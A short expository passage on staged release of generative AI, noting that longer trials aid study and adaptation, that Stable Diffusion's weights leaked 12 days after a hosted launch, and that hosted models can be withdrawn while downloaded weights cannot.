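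A longer trial gives people more time to adapt and researchers more time to study them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak may cut the trial short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
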